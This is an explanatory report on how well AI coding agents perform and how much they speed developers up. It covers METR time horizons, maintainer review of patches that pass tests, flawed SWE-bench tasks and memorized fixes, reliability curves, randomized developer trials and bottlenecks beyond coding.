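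A calculation from November 2026 suggests an even larger gap. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-style horizons with figures OpenAI and Google had published about their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. A factor of 33 is five doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at the recent pace.

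Naam estimated the METR-style horizons from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the companies may define a task or a success differently. If they count how long their own staff would take, the staff's familiarity with the code could explain much of the gap. Optimists will find it harder to explain why OpenAI's internal horizon, according to Naam, grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend implied. That conflicts with the messiness result, although four months is a short period for estimating a growth rate.

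### Code that passes its tests

METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) compared test scores with human review of the same code. METR took 18 issues from two of the open-source projects in its randomized trial: 15 from stdlib-js, which has 8 million lines of code, and 3 from hypothesis, which has 100,000. The issues had taken the maintainers 1.3 hours on average. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted them in a basic harness, without seeing the maintainers' tests.

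The agent's code passed the tests in 38% of attempts, give or take 19 percentage points. METR's staff then read 15 of the attempts and judged that none was ready to merge without substantial extra work.

Only 4 of those 15 attempts passed the maintainers' tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, and three had formatting or similar faults. Two had other problems, such as code that was hard to read or maintain, and one didn't correctly do what the issue asked.

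Four passing attempts are a very small sample. Even if half of all passing attempts were ready to merge, there would be a 1 in 16 chance that none of four picked at random were. Both projects are also large and mature, with strict standards, and a team building a prototype would accept much of what METR counted as a failure.

The 38% pass rate is surprisingly high if maintainers are really five or more times as fast as outsiders. An outsider would then need at least 6.5 hours for a typical issue, so an agent with a one-hour horizon should pass at most about 19% of the time. The margin of error is just wide enough to allow for the difference. Another likely reason is that the maintainers spent some of their 1.3 hours on tests and documentation, which the automatic score ignored, so the agent had to get only part of the job right.

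In a larger study published in March, METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The patches addressed 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues, and 265 of the patches had passed its tests. The maintainers worked in GitHub without knowing who or what had written each patch, and either accepted it or requested changes.

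Maintainers don't always agree with each other or with their own earlier decisions, so METR also showed them 47 human patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34% into an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance was on average 24 percentage points lower than the benchmark score, with a standard error of 2.7. METR concludes that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

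Overly strict maintainers don't seem to explain the result. METR repeated the analysis with a looser standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer considered it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches met that standard, yet the models' scores were still only about half of what the tests suggested. Some patches broke other code or failed to fix the issue, while others had only style or readability problems.

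The comparison disadvantages the agents because they had a single attempt and, unlike human contributors, no chance to respond to comments. METR thinks better instructions could prevent many of the faults. But the comparison also favors the agents, because METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, a fault it had found in all four passing attempts in 2025.

A forecaster would most like to know whether the gap is growing, and the study can't settle that:

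| Models and projects included | How much faster benchmark scores rose than acceptance | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| All five models, all three projects | 9.6 points a year | 5.5 |
| Only models that were the best available at release | 4.1 points a year | 12.1 |
| All five models, Sphinx only | 21.4 points a year | 7.6 |
| All five models, scikit-learn only | −12.1 points a year | 10.0 |

In scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than the benchmark score. METR considers the overall difference only weak evidence that usable work is improving more slowly than benchmark scores. Among the types of fault, the main improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, which suggests that agents can learn more than how to pass tests.

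### Faulty tests and memorized answers

SWE-bench Verified was losing credibility for other reasons too. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why the company stopped reporting scores on a benchmark it had created. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%).

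In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests require details that the description doesn't mention. For one issue in pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, so a correct solution fails if it has no function with that name. In another 18.8%, the tests check for extra functionality. One task from the mathematics library SymPy describes a single bug, but its tests cover three bugs that the original programmer fixed together.

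Those 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If the other tasks are sound, an agent that solved all of them and none of the faulty ones would score 83.6%, only slightly above the best score of November 2025. A slowdown in scores near the top of the scale would therefore be weak evidence that the agents' progress had slowed.

Memorization, by contrast, raises scores. The issues and their fixes are public, so companies' training data can include them. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 rounds, and all three gave some of the answers. GPT-5.2 reproduced the substance of one fix, including the exact new condition, from a fragment of the task's description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from another fix word for word. Gemini 3 Flash output details of a task's description and fix from its identifier alone. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered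 almost impossible.

Nobody has measured the net effect of these two faults on the scores. They probably also bias the results of METR's maintainer study in opposite directions. A memorized fix resembles one that maintainers once accepted, which would make agents' work look more acceptable than it is. Faulty tests would make it look less acceptable, because METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. To check that assumption, METR had maintainers review 31 failing patches for 27 issues, and found that the tests had rejected valid work on only one of the issues.

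OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. The best models' scores on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. One review used AI agents, with a researcher making the final decisions, and found 200 broken tasks. A separate review by software engineers found 249.

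If 30% of the tasks are broken, an agent that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some of the broken tasks have tests that check too little, so incomplete fixes can pass. OpenAI points out that programmers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, often after a long discussion, and not to judge every possible solution. METR's time horizons come from a different set of tasks, so these faults do not affect them.

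### Tasks that call for judgment

Some work has no answer that a test could check. Kinniment and colleagues included such tasks in METR's November 2026 update. When asked to design evaluations, the models produced nothing that METR's staff found useful. The models also had to score philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that they did worse than people. Kapoor welcomed the move toward more creative evaluations and said the models' weakness on open-ended tasks did not surprise him.

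*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. The test uses 92 pairs, selected from those on which experienced researchers tended to agree. Human researchers agree with the benchmark's answers an estimated 77% of the time, compared with 60% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, the standard error on the model's score is about 5 percentage points, so the score is barely distinguishable from guessing.

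Developers, like philosophers and people writing research proposals, have to make some choices before there is anything to test, such as which design to use. Companies can't easily use reinforcement learning to train models on such choices. In its 2025 comparison, METR suggested that a language model might judge the work where no test exists. If that works, companies could train agents directly to write readable, well-documented code. This is more likely to succeed than training them to choose research directions, which models still judge poorly.

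### Reliability on shorter tasks

A 50% success rate is too low for many uses, and a simple model predicts how much shorter a task must be for an agent to reach 80%. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that the task would take a person. If *H* is the 50% time horizon and *t* is the human time, then

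chance of success = 0.5^(*t*/*H*)

This is the formula for radioactive decay, with *H* as the half-life. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* gives one rationale, which is that a task consists of a series of steps and failing any of them can end the attempt. The success rate is 80% when *t*/*H* = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon.

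Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, from which Ord's formula predicts an 80% horizon of 3 hours 51 minutes. METR's figure is 1 hour 10 minutes, about a tenth of the 50% horizon. The next table compares Ord's formula with a curve of the kind METR fits, drawn through METR's two horizons for Opus 4.6.

| Human time | Success with a constant failure rate | Success on METR's type of curve |
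|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 97% | 87% |
| 1 hour 10 minutes | 93% | 80% |
| 4 hours | 79% | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 10% | 33% |

An agent's hazard rate is its chance of failing in the next minute, given that it has got that far. Assuming that this rate is constant overestimates the agent's success on short tasks and underestimates it on long ones. Ord has since concluded, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that the rate probably falls as a task continues.

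Differences between tasks could explain this, even if agents don't get more careful as they work. If some tasks require something an agent can't do and others suit it well, the agent will fail some short tasks and still complete some long ones. This explanation fits METR's observation that GPT-5 always passed about a third of the tasks near its horizon and always failed another third.

The ratio of one tenth between the 80% and 50% horizons may be too low, because a few failures on very easy tasks made METR's curve for Opus 4.6 unusually flat. But in the original paper the 80% horizons were a sixth to a quarter of the 50% horizons, which is also less than Ord's first model predicts. The choice of curve matters far more at higher success rates. The 99% horizon of Opus 4.6 would be about 10 minutes with a constant failure rate and 19 seconds with the kind of curve METR uses.

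### When handing over a task saves time

In the delegation model used earlier, a developer does the task by hand whenever the agent fails. If the task takes 60 minutes by hand, and prompting and review take 20, the expected time in minutes at a success rate of *p* is

20 + (1 − *p*) · 60

This is less than 60 minutes only if *p* is greater than one third. The developer needs 65 minutes on average at *p* = 0.25, 50 at 0.5, and 32 at 0.8.

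Steady progress can therefore slow developers down before it speeds them up. An agent that almost never succeeds does little harm because few people use it. Once it succeeds a quarter of the time, some impressive results encourage people to keep using it, but they lose five minutes per task. If its success rate then doubles to half, the agent clearly helps.

The table below illustrates this using METR's horizons for real models and a task that takes an outsider an hour. It gives every model the same slope as the hypothetical agent described earlier. One column counts every attempt that passes the tests as usable, and the other counts only half of them, roughly the share in the maintainer study.

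| Model | Chance of passing the tests | Expected time if all passing work is usable | Expected time if half is usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 10% | 74 minutes | 77 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 50% | 50 minutes | 65 minutes |
| o3 (April 2025) | 63% | 42 minutes | 61 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 73% | 36 minutes | 58 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 78% | 33 minutes | 56 minutes |

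If all passing work is usable, the developer already saves time with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If only half is usable, the developer first saves time with GPT-5, released six months later, and only a little. If reviewers reject half of the passing work, even an agent that passes every test can only cut the hour to 50 minutes.

The result is worse for a maintainer who could do the outsider's one-hour task in 12 minutes. Prompting and review alone take longer than that, so the agent wouldn't save time even if it always succeeded. To save time, maintainers would have to give the agent larger tasks, on which it fails more often, or spend much less time on instructions and checking.

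Developers can repair a flawed attempt instead of starting again, which makes delegation more attractive. In its 2025 comparison, METR estimated that making an attempt ready to merge would take 26 minutes if it had passed the tests and 42 minutes on average across all 15 attempts. The original work had taken 78 minutes. Suppose prompting and review again take 20 minutes. A developer who repairs the 38% of attempts that pass and redoes the rest by hand needs 20 + 0.38 × 26 + 0.62 × 78 ≈ 78 minutes, about as long as without the agent. A developer who repairs every attempt needs 20 + 42 = 62 minutes, a speedup of 1.26.

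Those repair times are rough guesses by METR's staff, who could see the finished human version and were not the projects' maintainers. If repairs took 58 minutes on average instead of 42, the gain would disappear.

A developer can also save time by predicting which tasks an agent will fail. Suppose the agent always succeeds on a third of the developer's one-hour tasks, always fails on another third, and succeeds half the time on the rest. If a delegated task takes the developer 20 minutes when the agent succeeds and 80 when it fails, delegating everything takes an average of 50 minutes per task. If the developer instead does the tasks the agent always fails, the average falls to (20 + 60 + 50) / 3 = 43 minutes. Two developers using the same model can therefore get different speedups because one has learned which tasks it does badly.

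The time spent prompting the agent and reviewing its work matters as much as the agent's success rate. The next table shows the expected time for the same one-hour task with three different amounts of prompting and review time.

| Success rate | 10 minutes of prompting and review | 20 minutes | 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 55 minutes | 65 minutes | 85 minutes |
| 50% | 40 minutes | 50 minutes | 70 minutes |
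| 80% | 22 minutes | 32 minutes | 52 minutes |
| Success rate needed to break even | 17% | 33% | 67% |

Better agents may take longer to prompt and review. If an agent's success rate rises from 50% to 80% but its code becomes long enough to raise prompting and review time from 20 minutes to 40, the expected time per task rises from 50 minutes to 52, not counting any wait for a colleague to review the change.

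## Whether developers finish tasks faster with AI

An agent saves a developer time only if it succeeds often enough to make up for the time spent prompting it and reviewing its work. Few people know how often agents succeed on their own work or how much time prompting and review take. Randomized trials avoid this problem by randomly choosing which developers may use AI, or on which tasks, and comparing how long the work takes when AI is allowed and when it isn't. Early trials found that developers worked faster when allowed to use AI, but in 2025 METR found that they worked more slowly. When METR repeated the experiment, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

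### Trials of autocomplete and early assistants

*The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial from May and June 2022 in which 95 programmers, hired through the freelancing site Upwork, were asked to write a simple web server in JavaScript. A randomly chosen 45 of them were given GitHub Copilot, then an autocomplete tool. The server had to pass twelve tests that the programmers could see, and faster work earned more, from $20 to $160. Thirty-five people in each group finished, taking an average of 71 minutes with Copilot and 161 without. That is 55.8% less time (interval 21% to 89%), or a speedup of 2.26.

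The task suited Copilot because everyone started from an almost empty project, so nobody could benefit from already knowing the code. Becker and colleagues also point out that models have probably seen many similar servers in training. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or GitHub, which sells the tool.

In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers one complex task of the kind a large company might need. Engineers with access to three AI features in Google's internal tools took about 21% less time. The estimate is imprecise. The researchers call their confidence interval "large" and don't publish its bounds, according to *Academic Research on AI-Assisted Programming Productivity*. They also warn against assuming that the effect of Google's tools in summer 2024 applies to other tools or later years.

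To study ordinary work, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, used three experiments that companies had run while deciding whether to adopt Copilot:

| Company | Developers | Period | How access differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1,746 | September 2022 to April 2023 | About half received access |
| Accenture | 320 | July to December 2023 | 61% received access |
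| Anonymous electronics manufacturer | 3,054 | September to October 2023 | Teams received access in random order |

At Microsoft, only 8.5% of developers with access to the AI tools signed up in the first two weeks. Reminder emails the following February raised the share to 42.5%. The company ended its experiment early because developers in the control group had heard about AI tools and wanted them too.

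Cui and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on developers who used Copilot because the experiment gave them access. For example, access might raise the share of developers using Copilot by 40 percentage points and the whole group's output by 10%. If access affects output only through use, the effect on those extra users is 10% / 0.4 = 25%. Using a more elaborate version of this method, they estimated that Copilot raised the number of completed pull requests by 26%, with a standard error of 10.3 points, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 6% to 46%. Less experienced developers gained more.

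The interval is wide, even with almost 5,000 developers, because individual output varies so much. Microsoft's developers completed fewer than one pull request a week on average, and in most weeks they completed none. The journal version of *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* also reports that results varied between the three experiments. A 26% increase in pull requests would mean 21% less time for each if their size and developers' working hours stayed the same, but the experiments did not measure time.

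### METR's trial of early 2025

The trial by Becker and colleagues tested AI with developers who knew their projects well. The 16 participants were regular contributors to open-source projects that averaged 1.1 million lines of code. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years and made about 1,500 commits each. METR paid them $150 an hour.

Each developer listed bug fixes, features and other changes they wanted to make, and split up anything likely to take more than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on the task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time. They reported how long they worked on each task, including time spent on changes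 reviewers asked for, and usually recorded their screens.

They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. To compare the two groups, Becker and colleagues fitted this equation:

log(time taken) = *α* + *β* · AI + *δ* · log(forecast time without AI)

"AI" is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise. The forecast adjusts for difficulty, and the coin flip could not influence it because developers made it before the flip. The ratio of time with AI to time without is e^*β*. This was 1.19, so tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with an interval of 2% to 39%. Simply comparing average times gives 34% longer, but the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder.

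| Who estimated the effect of AI | Change in time |
|---|---|
| 34 economists, in advance | 39% less |
| 54 machine-learning experts, in advance | 38% less |
| The developers, before each task | 24% less |
| The developers, after the study | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

In a note on how it communicated the results, METR (2025) calls the gap between the time developers believed AI saved them and the measured effect much more robust than the slowdown itself. Even a slowdown of 2% would be far from the 20% saving they believed in. But the slowdown's confidence interval comes close to zero, and one alternative calculation gives a somewhat wider interval, so METR considered playing down the slowdown. It decided against that partly because the result was in tension with its own work on time horizons, and it wanted readers to see both.

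### Why the developers were slower

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes, using interviews, surveys and 143 hours of screen recordings. They found evidence that five contributed.

One factor in the slowdown was how well the developers knew their code. With AI, they lost more time on familiar kinds of task than on unfamiliar ones. A participant who had never used Git hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically at certain points, thought the task would have taken three hours longer without AI. Another said that an agent could not do better than the dedicated maintainer of a very specialized part of the code.

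The size and age of the projects also made the work harder for the AI, which sometimes edited unrelated parts of a file. The developers relied on knowledge that nobody had written down. For example, they might know that an odd-looking line had to stay because old data depended on it.

The tools were unreliable too. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions, and 56% of them said they often had to make major changes to AI-written code. One participant spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then discarded all the changes and did the work by hand. In the recordings with AI allowed, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and another 4% waiting for it. They spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but not by enough to offset the time added elsewhere.

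The fifth cause was developers' optimism about AI. They could have avoided losing time by not using AI when it slowed them down, but they kept using it because they believed it was saving them time.

Several mundane explanations for the slowdown don't fit the data. Developers who used similar editors with and without AI still took 24% longer when they used AI. Screen recordings showed almost the same slowdown as the times developers reported. Some changes had not gone through review when the study ended, but the estimated slowdown stayed between 14% and 23% even under extreme assumptions about how long the remaining work would take. Developers rarely cheated, using AI in 3 of 54 recordings of tasks where it was not allowed.

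Lack of practice is harder to rule out as a cause of the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, although the slowdown did not shrink noticeably over the first 50 hours of use. The one developer recorded as having more than 50 hours of Cursor experience worked about 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second developer told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours. Including that developer reduces the speedup to about zero. All the subgroup comparisons are fragile in this way, and Becker and colleagues present them only as suggestive.

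Developers may also have done more work on the tasks with AI. They wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast time, although chance could explain a difference that large (*p* = 0.16). But if this extra work explained the slowdown, the developers who said AI had led them to expand their tasks should have been slowed down more than the others, and they were slowed down less.

### How the slowdown fits with rising benchmark scores

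Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of about an hour, meaning that it could complete half of the tasks that take people about that long on its own. The tasks in the trial took two hours on average. Still, it seems odd that such a model would slow down developers who can choose when to use it.

The tasks in the trial don't seem to have been unusually difficult to program. METR considers Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 38% pass rate on 18 of them similar to its success rate on METR's own one-hour tasks. The problems were in the parts of the work that the tests didn't check. All 15 attempts that METR reviewed by hand had at least three of the five kinds of fault it looked for.

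*Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality* (Becker, 2025), a talk by one of the trial's researchers, considers the conflict in terms of what each method measures. Benchmarks measure whether code works, while the trial counted only time saved on changes that met the project's standards. The trial's baseline was also people who had spent years on their projects, rather than newcomers. The earlier delegation arithmetic gives little or no time saving under those conditions.

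That better explains why developers didn't get faster than why they got slower, because they could have gone back to working by hand. The slowdown also has to be explained by their mistaken belief that AI was helping. If that belief kept them using AI, part of the slowdown could disappear once developers learn when to stop using it, even without better models.

*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) attributes the difference between the results of METR's trial and the 2022 Copilot trial to task complexity. That is plausible, but the trials also differ in the tools, the participants, their knowledge of the code and the standard the work had to meet. Google's engineers saved time even though their task was also complex.

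### The follow-up trial

In August 2025 METR began a second trial, with 10 developers from the first and 47 new ones. They completed more than 800 tasks in 143 code bases, some smaller and newer than those in the first trial. METR again randomly chose the tasks on which developers could use AI, and paid them $50 an hour instead of $150. By then many open-source developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

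The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, and the new ones 4% less. Here are the results next to those of the earlier trials:

| Trial | Participants and work | Change with AI | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 95 freelancers, one small program | 56% less time | 21% to 89% less |
| Paradis and colleagues | 96 Google engineers, one complex task | 21% less time | Wide, bounds not published |
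| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 company developers, ordinary work | 26% more pull requests | About 6% to 46% more |
| Becker and colleagues | 16 open-source developers, 246 of their own tasks | 19% more time | 2% to 39% more |
| METR, returning developers | 10 from the first trial | 18% less time | 38% less to 9% more |
| METR, new developers | 47 from more varied projects | 4% less time | 15% less to 9% more |

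Both results from the second trial are consistent with AI making no difference. The evidence of a change since the first trial is a little stronger. The ratio of time with AI to time without it fell 31%, from 1.19 for the original 16 developers to 0.82 for the 10 who returned. If the two estimates are independent and the returning developers were typical of the original group, the interval for that fall is about 5% to 50%. So the tools, or the developers' use of them, probably improved, unless the tasks in the second trial suited AI better for some other reason.

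More surprisingly, the new developers' estimated saving was smaller than that of the returning developers. The new group had more small, new projects, on which Becker and colleagues had suggested AI might help much more. The two intervals overlap so much that the difference may be due to chance, but the result doesn't support the idea that large, old code bases were the main problem.

### How missing developers and tasks bias the estimate

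METR thinks the true time saving was probably larger than these figures, because the trial missed much of the work developers expected AI to help with most.

The developers least willing to work without AI were also the least likely to take part in the trial, which could make it understate how much time AI saves. Suppose four out of five developers save 5% of their time with AI and the fifth saves 50%. The average saving is 14%, but if the fifth developer refuses to take part, the trial finds 5%. Cutting the pay to $50 an hour made this problem worse, because it gave the developers who most disliked working without AI less reason to take part.

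The developers who did join chose which tasks to submit, and 30% to 50% of them held some back. One participant avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. A developer with one task like that and nine others that take 2 hours either way would need 38 hours without AI and 20 with it, a saving of 47%. If the developer withheld the long task, the trial would show no saving.

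METR's equation averages logarithms, so a 20-hour task counts no more than a 2-hour one. If many developers like the one in this example submitted all their tasks, the equation would give a saving of about 21%, since 0.1^(1/10) = 0.79. An employer who pays by the hour would care about the 47% saving in total hours.

Some developers did not finish tasks after learning that they could not use AI. If they gave up on the tasks that were taking too long, the completed tasks would make working without AI look faster than it is.

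Parallel agents also make it unclear how long a task took. A developer might run agents on two tasks at once and finish both in an hour. If the developer reports an hour for each, the trial records two hours for one hour of work, and AI looks less useful than it was. AI can also look more useful than it was, if the developer reports the time spent writing prompts but forgets the interruptions and checking that followed. Assigning tasks by coin flip doesn't correct these errors, because they mostly affect tasks on which AI is allowed.

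Some developers also said that the quality of their work differed when they used AI, for example in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote. The time saved could understate the benefit of AI if it led them to write more tests and documentation, or overstate it if they wrote less.

On balance, these problems probably make AI look less useful than it was. The size of this effect depends on whether developers know which tasks AI speeds up, and the first trial gives reason to doubt that they do. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) checked this using METR's published data. Across the whole sample, developers took 6% less time with AI. On tasks where they had predicted AI would save at least an hour, they took 12% less time, compared with 5% on the rest. Developers therefore seem to have some ability to predict where AI helps,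 but TFD chose the one-hour cutoff partly because it produced a large difference, and gives no uncertainty intervals.

TFD estimates a time saving of 25% for the developer who gained most. If half of the tasks and developers are missing from the data, and they resemble those with the largest gains, TFD estimates an overall saving of 20%. Half is a high guess, because METR's survey found that up to half of developers withheld *some* tasks, which could be a small part of their work. But nobody knows whether the missing tasks resemble any in the data.

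The next table starts from the 6% saving in the sample and shows how the total saving depends on the work missing from the sample. The shares are based on how long the work would take without AI.

| Share of work missing | 20% saved on missing work | 50% saved | 80% saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 10% | 13% |
| 25% | 10% | 17% | 25% |
| 50% | 13% | 28% | 43% |

The corner values correspond to speedups of about 1.08 and 1.75. The trial can't distinguish between them, even though a manager might hardly notice the first and the second would change how many people a project needs. This is why METR calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much the speedup has increased. METR believes developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but bases this largely on conversations with participants.

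METR's *Progress Report* (2026) uses more confident language, saying the new data suggest that recent models speed developers up materially, though it also calls this type of trial unreliable. A speedup is plausible given the likely bias, but two intervals that both include zero are not enough evidence to call it material.

### Experiments reported later in 2026

Three small, later experiments tested AI on tasks that the researchers or a company had set, so developers could not withhold the ones they wanted to use AI for.

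The largest randomized study of these, *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), had 54 computer science students build a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. One group had an agent that edited their code, while the other had a chatbot that gave only short, general examples, so those students had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools used GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. The students with the agent finished faster and met more of the requirements.

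The agent group also understood their code less well, scoring much lower than the chatbot group on a quiz about what their own program contained and how it worked. All the students then had to extend their program with only the chatbot to help. The agent group did slightly better at this, but apparently because they started from a more complete program. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse. If a trial measured only the time taken to finish the first task, the agent would look like a clear success, and any time the developer lost later would not be counted. The experiment can't show how large that loss would be for a professional, who might use the agent again.

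Professional developers had less success in *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), a test at a robotics company. On the first day, two developers tried each of six tasks with an agent and two tried it without. Those with the agent finished within the time limit in 3 of 12 attempts, compared with 9 of 12 for those without it. In one task with a 30-minute limit, the developers without AI needed 14 and 26 minutes, while both developers with the agent ran out of time. The agent helped a little with documentation, though nobody finished that task. With so few people, a slow developer or an unfamiliar tool could account for much of the difference, but the result suggests that the slowdown of early 2025 may not be over everywhere.

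In *How Do Developers Interact with AI?* (2026), 62 people with AI and 14 without it had up to 25 minutes to work on a programming task. The AI group completed more of every part of the task. They could use any assistants they liked, and some used several, so the result doesn't show what any one tool contributed.

None of these experiments tells an experienced developer what the agents of late 2026 would do for work on their own code.

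### What developers' own estimates are worth

Because there are so few good trials, people often rely on developers' own estimates of how much time AI saves them. The developers in METR's first trial were wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated reasonably well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), but they misjudged the difference AI made. That difference is harder to estimate because nobody does the same task twice under the same conditions, once with AI and once without.

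Developers don't consistently exaggerate how much AI speeds them up, so researchers can't correct their estimates by a fixed amount. METR's participants believed AI had made them faster when it hadn't, but the freelancers in the trial by Peng and colleagues underestimated their gain. They guessed that Copilot had made them 35% more productive, while their measured speedup of 2.26 means they did 126% more work per hour. The freelancers had one short task with a clear finish, which may have made it harder to overlook wasted time but easier to forget how long such a task usually takes.

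Developers may overestimate the time AI saves because working with it takes less effort and so seems quicker. Some of METR's participants found it easier, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of engineers who use coding agents, gives this explanation little support, since the engineers' ratings of mental effort were almost unrelated to the hours they said AI saved them (a correlation of 0.11).

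The same study shows that a question about hours saved can miss the time spent dealing with code that colleagues produced with AI, because it covers only the respondent's own tool. Such a question also leaves out fatigue. In the study, 31% of the engineers who used agents said that agents had increased their mental load, although 51% said the opposite. When the engineers described what slowed them down, about half of the 67 useful answers mentioned wrong or poor output, and 18% mentioned checking it.

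Self-reports are still useful for finding out which tools developers use, what frustrates them and which tasks they would hate to do by hand. If a developer refuses to work without AI, even for $50 an hour, that is stronger evidence that they value AI than a survey answer, because refusing costs them money. But their reason could be comfort as much as speed.

### An experiment that could settle the question

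METR is considering several new designs, each of which fixes one problem but leaves or worsens another. Giving everyone the same tasks prevents developers from withholding any, but the tasks are then no longer their own work. Randomly assigning AI access by developer instead of by task also reduces the bias from withheld tasks. But half of the participants would have to give up AI completely, so more of them would refuse, and the estimate would be less precise for the same number of people. More developers might accept the conditions if the experiments were shorter and paid more.

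Combining these ideas could work better than any one of them. Team leaders, rather than developers, would choose tasks from a project's ordinary backlog before anyone knew when AI would be allowed. Each developer would then be randomly assigned alternating blocks of several days with and without AI. Researchers would count the tasks each developer finished in a block, weighted by forecast difficulty, so nobody would have to divide an hour among tasks that agents worked on in parallel. Reviewers who did not know which changes involved AI would judge the quality.

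The first trial gives a rough idea of what a more precise one would cost. On the logarithmic scale, its interval extended about 0.155 on either side of the estimate. Narrowing that to 0.05, or about 5%, would take (0.155 / 0.05)² = 9.6 times as many tasks, or roughly 2,400. At two hours per task and $150 an hour, the developers' pay would come to about $700,000. A hundred developers could do the work in a little more than a week each.

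Short trials are useful because AI tools change so quickly. Four new frontier models came out during a trial of AI in biology (METR, 2026). A trial lasting a few weeks could at least produce results about tools that people still use, but developers would have little time to get better at using them.

Even this trial would need developers who agree to work without AI and are still good at it. Becker and colleagues note that developers' skills may fade as they rely on AI more, in which case AI's advantage would grow partly because people had become slower without it. A firm that doesn't intend to give up AI would find it easier and more useful to compare this year's agent with last year's, or close supervision with light supervision. Nobody would have to work without AI, so far fewer developers would have a reason to refuse or to hold back their best tasks.

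## Whether faster coding becomes more shipped software

Coding is only part of the work of producing software. How much a firm gains from faster coding depends on coding's share of that work and on how the extra code affects later steps such as review and testing.

### The arithmetic of slow steps

If coding takes a share *s* of the total time, AI makes coding *k* times as fast, and everything else takes as long as before, then

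overall speedup = 1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*)

The consulting firm Bain puts writing and testing code at 25% to 35% of the work of developing software, according to *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved*, so 30% is a reasonable assumption for a typical firm. At 30%, doubling coding speed would make development as a whole 1 / (0.7 + 0.15) = 1.18 times as fast, and making coding instant would make it 1 / 0.7 = 1.43 times as fast.

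| Coding | Other steps | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as fast | Unchanged | 1.18 |
| Ten times as fast | Unchanged | 1.37 |
| Instant | Unchanged | 1.43 |
| Twice as fast | 1.25 times as fast | 1.41 |
| Twice as fast | 10% longer | 1.09 |

Once coding is twice as fast, modestly speeding up the other steps helps about as much as eliminating the remaining coding time. But if the extra code makes the other steps take about 21% longer, the firm gains nothing.

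The formula assumes that people can use the time they save on coding for the other steps. A developer working alone can do that, but in a larger firm whose reviewers have no spare time, output won't rise until some developers start reviewing.

### Finished work at 718 firms

Chen and Stratton's data cover both coding and completed tasks for about 700,000 workers from January 2021 to March 2026. The data combine coding activity on GitHub with calendars and records from Jira, which teams use to track tasks. A Jira task, called an issue, counts as resolved once the code for it is in use.

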